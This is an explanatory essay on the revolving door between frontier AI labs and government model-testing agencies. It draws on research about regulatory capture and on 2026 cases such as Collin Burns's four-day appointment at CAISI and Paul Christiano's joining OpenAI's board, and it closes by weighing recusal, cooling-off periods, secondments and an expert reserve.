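A government that wants to test frontier models needs people who understand them, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. It can hire them from the labs, which can later hire them back. Movement in either direction between a public body and the industry it oversees or buys from is called the revolving door. Studies of other industries have found that it makes some officials too lenient and others tougher. In the best-known American case in AI, an official apparently lost his job because the government was already in a dispute with his former employer.

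### Expertise or capture?

Supporters of the revolving door say it brings expertise into government. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where a lab's tests are likely to be weak, and a lab that employs a former official better understands regulators' concerns. Critics say it leads to capture, in which a public body serves the industry it should oversee. Officials who want an industry job may go easy on potential employers, and former officials may sell access to friends still in government.

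It is hard to tell whether former officials are hired for their expertise or their contacts, because they usually have both. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists knew as much about Congress as before but had lost a powerful contact. Their revenue immediately fell by 24 percent and stayed lower for a long time. It fell further if the senator had been senior or had sat on important committees. Clients had evidently been paying for access. The remaining 76 percent of their revenue could reflect expertise or contacts with other politicians.

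Officials can also do favours before they leave. US patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and some later join law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have offered them a job. Later inventors cited these patents less often than usual, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that examiners like to join firms whose applications are good.

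In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, and 284 civil cases they worked on about misleading accounts. They judged how hard the lawyers had fought by the money recovered, whether criminal charges accompanied the case and whether the SEC sued the chief executive personally. On average, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had fought harder than their colleagues, perhaps because defence firms want lawyers who have shown that they can win. The study found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

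The results may differ because of what a future employer can see. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice, so leniency helps the law firm and carries little risk for the examiner. A trial lawyer who gives way in open court looks incompetent. Government staff who test AI models could resemble either. If they publish a serious fault in a model, they show a skill that every lab needs, including the lab that built the model. If their results stay secret, only the lab knows how thorough they were, and it may prefer to hire someone less thorough. Nobody has tested this in AI, but it suggests that a decision to stop publishing results could affect how officials behave as well as what the public learns.

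### Who has moved

UK AISI recruited several of its leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has worked there under both presidents.

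People have also gone from government to the labs. Tomek Korbak left UK AISI for OpenAI, which later dismissed him. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister whose government founded AISI, now advises Anthropic, according to Financial News (2026).

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited people who worked for Trump. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's plan for AI, joined OpenAI that July to lead a team working on policy and the company's own governance. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, the company's chief strategy officer welcomed him as someone who would challenge its thinking. The Next Web (2026) interpreted the hire as OpenAI securing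 a Washington insider while the government was putting pressure on Anthropic. The first explanation emphasizes Ball's expertise and the second his access to government, and his job could easily involve both.

The most detailed count is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which lists 98 former senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry by 3 August 2026. Nine days later the group put the number above 100. Its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine. More than half went elsewhere in the industry, which the group defines broadly to include chip makers, defence contractors, lobbyists, consultants and investors.

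The Revolving Door Project campaigns to keep these 98 people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. A list of jobs can't show whether anyone did a company a favour. It is also hard to judge whether 98 is a large number without knowing how many officials went into other industries. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, so even if all 98 had held one, they would be about 2.5 percent of the total.

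The study of lobbyists suggests another reading of the list, because a contact loses value when the politician leaves office. Biden left in January 2025, so his former staff would have little access to offer for the next four years. Companies that hired them after that may have wanted their knowledge. Katrina Mulligan, for example, is a former defence official who now runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. The companies may also have been preparing for the next Democratic president, as the project suspects. Or they may have found good candidates who were looking for work. The project accepts that Trump's cuts may have forced career officials out.

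Some people would have had much the same careers without their time in government. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 people who had been in charge of AI at federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. This is another example of the selection effect, because people who came from industry may have returned to it without being recruited by a company hoping for favours. However, chief AI officers mainly oversee how their own agencies use AI, so their careers may not resemble those of people who test frontier models.

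### Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration

Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration were poor even before they broke down. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company had aggravated Trump's AI officials by opposing a proposed ban on state AI laws and hiring several former Biden staff.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove safeguards against using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei refused. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic filed two lawsuits in March, claiming illegal retaliation. A judge in California soon blocked the wider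 ban, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation, as The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reports. Employees of rival labs supported Anthropic, but they had no say in the government's decision.

The two sides began talking again because of Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported on 17 April that a meeting with Amodei was planned. But in June the administration used export rules to stop Anthropic from selling its two most advanced models to foreigners, and the company took them offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions almost three weeks later, saying Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV.

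Personal dislike seems to have made Anthropic's disputes with the government worse. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that personality clashes contributed to the June shutdown, and that dislike between negotiators contributed to the earlier fight with the Pentagon. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated but blamed Anthropic for communicating badly in both.

If so, someone both sides trusted might have helped, and Anthropic already had people who knew the White House. Liddell joined its board the same month Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands. Harrison Fields, a former deputy press secretary to Trump, had consulted for the company since at least 2025. The Daily Beast suggests that Fields may have helped restart the talks in April. But he was already working for Anthropic when relations collapsed, so his presence alone can't explain why they improved.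 The government's interest in Mythos is a better explanation.

Anthropic kept trying to find common ground with the Trump administration. In August it made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who had worked in President Obama's White House, its first head of global affairs, and this is one of his tasks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. A conservative friend of his told Reuters that Cuéllar would be open-minded about the administration's positions, so he has at least some ties outside his own party.

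Hiring former officials had also given Anthropic's critics something to use against it. On 1 March, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group. Yet OpenAI had hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic and had much smoother relations with the White House. The hires therefore probably didn't cause the hostility by themselves, although a few well-known AI specialists may have annoyed Sacks more than the total number of hires did. The hires made it easier for people who already disliked Anthropic to treat it as part of the Democratic Party.

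### Collin Burns's short appointment

During this dispute, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, to lead CAISI. His appointment in April 2026 ended within days, and accounts differ about when and why.

The Washington Post reported that Burns started work on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. MeriTalk, also relying on the Post, writes that the White House acted after it realised where he had worked.

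*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a different account from the Commerce Department. The department said it had selected Chris Fall as director while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction withdrew that claim.

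Both accounts of the timing may be true, since a person can start work before the paperwork is complete. The reasons are less clear. Commerce gave none, and the claim that the White House discovered Burns's background late is surprising, because his career was public and was presumably why Commerce wanted him. Perhaps the department did not check its choice with the White House first.

These accounts also don't explain what officials were afraid of. If they thought Burns would favour Anthropic, they could have told him to leave decisions about its models to a deputy. That would not have reassured them if they thought he shared Anthropic's opinions about AI or would tell old colleagues what the government was planning. They evidently didn't object to all contact with the company, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos by then and the White House was arranging to meet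 Amodei. They seem to have objected to a former employee helping to judge the company.

### CAISI after Burns

Choosing Fall, a director without ties to a lab, did not bring CAISI stability. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and he lasted about three months at CAISI. When he resigned in July without a public explanation, Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, also became CAISI's acting director, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

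CAISI had also begun to lose its ability to speak independently. In June, Senator Budd's office asked two White House officials, in *CAISI Letter* (2026), about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. CAISI had previously published assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it revealed little about how it tested them. In July the White House launched a programme to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies, but did not name CAISI as a participant. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that, under Trump's order of 2 June, AI companies can choose whether to submit new models for government review.

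The White House was losing its own specialists at the same time. Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council in March, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan announced in June that he would leave, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Thomas Lind, a senior adviser to the national cyber director, was also planning to leave. People who left took their knowledge of the labs with them, and their successors had to build new relationships with the companies the government was trying to influence.

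By November CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent director. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

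Both predictions could come true. A centre with more money and less freedom to publish might run better tests whose results only the White House and the tested company see. Its staff would have fewer chances to build the kind of public reputation for toughness that the SEC's trial lawyers have.

### Paul Christiano's two positions

At CAISI, Christiano worked on testing frontier models, including for abilities that could threaten national security. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the safety committee that Zico Kolter chairs.

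He kept his government job. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, describes him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI. Its announcement ends with a note that in that job he will stay out of everything related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) gives a slightly different impression, saying that he "served" as an adviser and will join the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The foundation says he can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

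Christiano would have needed to stay out of more than OpenAI's affairs, because if he helped CAISI test a model from Anthropic or Google, he might learn something valuable about a competitor of the company his board controls. Staying out of every evaluation prevents this, but it takes him away from some of the work he was best qualified to do at a very small agency. He also still knows what he learned about rivals' models before September.

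His new position lets knowledge flow more easily from the government to OpenAI than the other way. He knows what a government tester would ask and can put the same questions to OpenAI's managers, but he can't use what he learns inside OpenAI to help CAISI test its models. This protects the company's secrets but also means the government gains little from having an adviser on OpenAI's board.

Christiano's reasons for joining had more to do with danger than with OpenAI's relations with the government. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He argued that OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably by improving its precautions. He also wanted outsiders to judge every developer by "externally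 verifiable behavior and results". Government tests are one way to get such results, but he can no longer take part in them. He doesn't mention his job at CAISI in the statement.

### When is a former employer a bridge?

The government removed Burns from CAISI even though he had left Anthropic before he went there. Christiano joined OpenAI's board while he was working for CAISI and was allowed to stay. Conflict-of-interest rules normally treat a current position as a more serious problem than a past one, so they can't explain why Burns was removed and Christiano wasn't.

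Several other factors might explain why the two cases had different outcomes. Burns was going to run CAISI, while Christiano only advises it and had promised to stay out of evaluations. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court but had no comparable dispute with OpenAI. Two cases can't show which of these factors mattered most, though the reports about Burns all suggest that his link to Anthropic did.

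The same tie may help or harm depending on how hostile the two sides already are, as with the opposing lawyers whom Uribe and colleagues studied. An official's ties to a former employer seem most useful when the government and the company want the same thing from that official, such as an accurate test of a model. Once they are in open conflict, each has reason to wonder whose side the official is on. Kruger's argument about people with two loyalties leads to the same expectation.

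UK AISI's leaders have not had Burns's difficulties, even though several came from labs whose models AISI tests. But the British government has not had a public fight with OpenAI or Google DeepMind like the American government's fight with Anthropic. AISI also cannot stop a release, so companies have less to fear from its staff. Good relations with the labs may be the reason AISI could easily hire from them, not a result of that hiring. Britain would be a better test if its government fell out with one of those companies and kept that company's former employees in charge of AISI.

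Hiring from several labs should also help. If all of an agency's experts came from OpenAI, Anthropic might suspect them of favouring their old employer, and OpenAI might worry that they knew too much about it. Experts from different labs can check each other's judgement, and no company can easily claim that a rival controls the agency.

Links to a political party are less reliable. Former Biden officials could have helped a lab talk to the White House in 2024, but a year later Trump's advisers held those same officials against Anthropic, even though the officials had done nothing new. Hiring from both parties, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, can protect a lab, but it didn't protect Anthropic in 2026.

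### Four possible remedies

American law already limits officials' conflicts of interest. Officials generally may not work on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of an organisation where they are a director. For a year after leaving a private employer, they should usually stay out of specific matters involving that employer unless their agency gives permission. After they leave government, they may never represent anyone before it on a specific case or contract they personally handled, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. But an official can still join a company whose models they tested and advise it in private.

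Governments can add to these rules by requiring people to recuse themselves from decisions in which they have an interest, or to wait out a cooling-off period before taking certain jobs or contacting old colleagues. Governments can also borrow staff on secondment or keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.

| Remedy | What it can prevent | What it doesn't prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
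| Recusal | Decisions about a company by someone with ties to it | Sympathy for the company's views, or private advice to colleagues | The agency loses the person's knowledge where it may be most useful |
| Cooling-off period | Quick sale of contacts and recent inside information | Favours done in the hope of a later job | Fewer specialists agree to work for the government |
| Secondment | A permanent loss of staff | Loyalty to the employer who is waiting for the person's return | The agency must keep rivals' secrets from the visitor |
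| Reserve of experts | A crisis in which the government has nobody to call | Conflicts over shares and current jobs | Pay, security checks and regular training |

Recusal works best for ordinary technical staff in an agency with enough other people to cover for them. Suppose an agency has 12 testers, four from each of three labs, and nobody may test a former employer's models. Eight testers could still work on each lab's models. If the agency refused to hire anyone who had worked at a lab, it would lose all 12. A director is harder to cover for. Deciding how to deal with Anthropic would have been a central part of Burns's job, and a deputy who made those decisions would still have reported to him.

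A cooling-off period after government service makes a former official's contacts less valuable, because those people may be replaced or forget the official in the meantime. It may also make favours like the patent examiners' less tempting, because a company can't use its new employee straight away. But AI specialists already give up a lot to work for the government. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year at a lab and $200,000 at an agency. Two years of service cost her $1.6 million. If she must then spend a year at a university on the same $200,000 salary before returning to a lab, the cost rises to $2.4 million, and her technical knowledge becomes a year older. A narrower rule that let her return immediately but barred her from contacting the agency would cost her much less and still limit the sale of access.

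Secondments could give a government current knowledge without asking anyone to abandon a career, but the main American law for exchanging staff with outside organisations excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier labs. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress could open it to them with safeguards against undue influence. One possible safeguard is the nuclear industry's rule that visiting inspectors can't inspect their own company's plants. That rule would not be enough for AI, because a secondee from OpenAI who tested only other labs' models would still see what OpenAI's rivals most want to hide. Borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits is safer because they don't sell competing models.

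The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI experts. The government would check their backgrounds in advance, train them together and call on them in an emergency such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. The government needs such a reserve because even its faster hiring methods usually take three to six months. The highest security clearances can take more than a year, and only American citizens can get them, which excludes many of the people who build frontier models in the United States.

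Reservists would work as special government employees, a category that lets people serve for short periods while keeping another job. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sacks held his White House post on these terms, which limited him to 130 nonconsecutive days of service. That would be enough time to help in a crisis. But lab experts often own shares in their employers, and few would sell those shares for a few weeks of public work. Their employers may also refuse to release them, since a lab is likely to need its best security staff during the same emergency.

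A reserve also can't replace permanent staff, because somebody in government has to notice that a model is dangerous before anyone calls the reservists. In November 2026, the American centre responsible for testing models had no permanent director.
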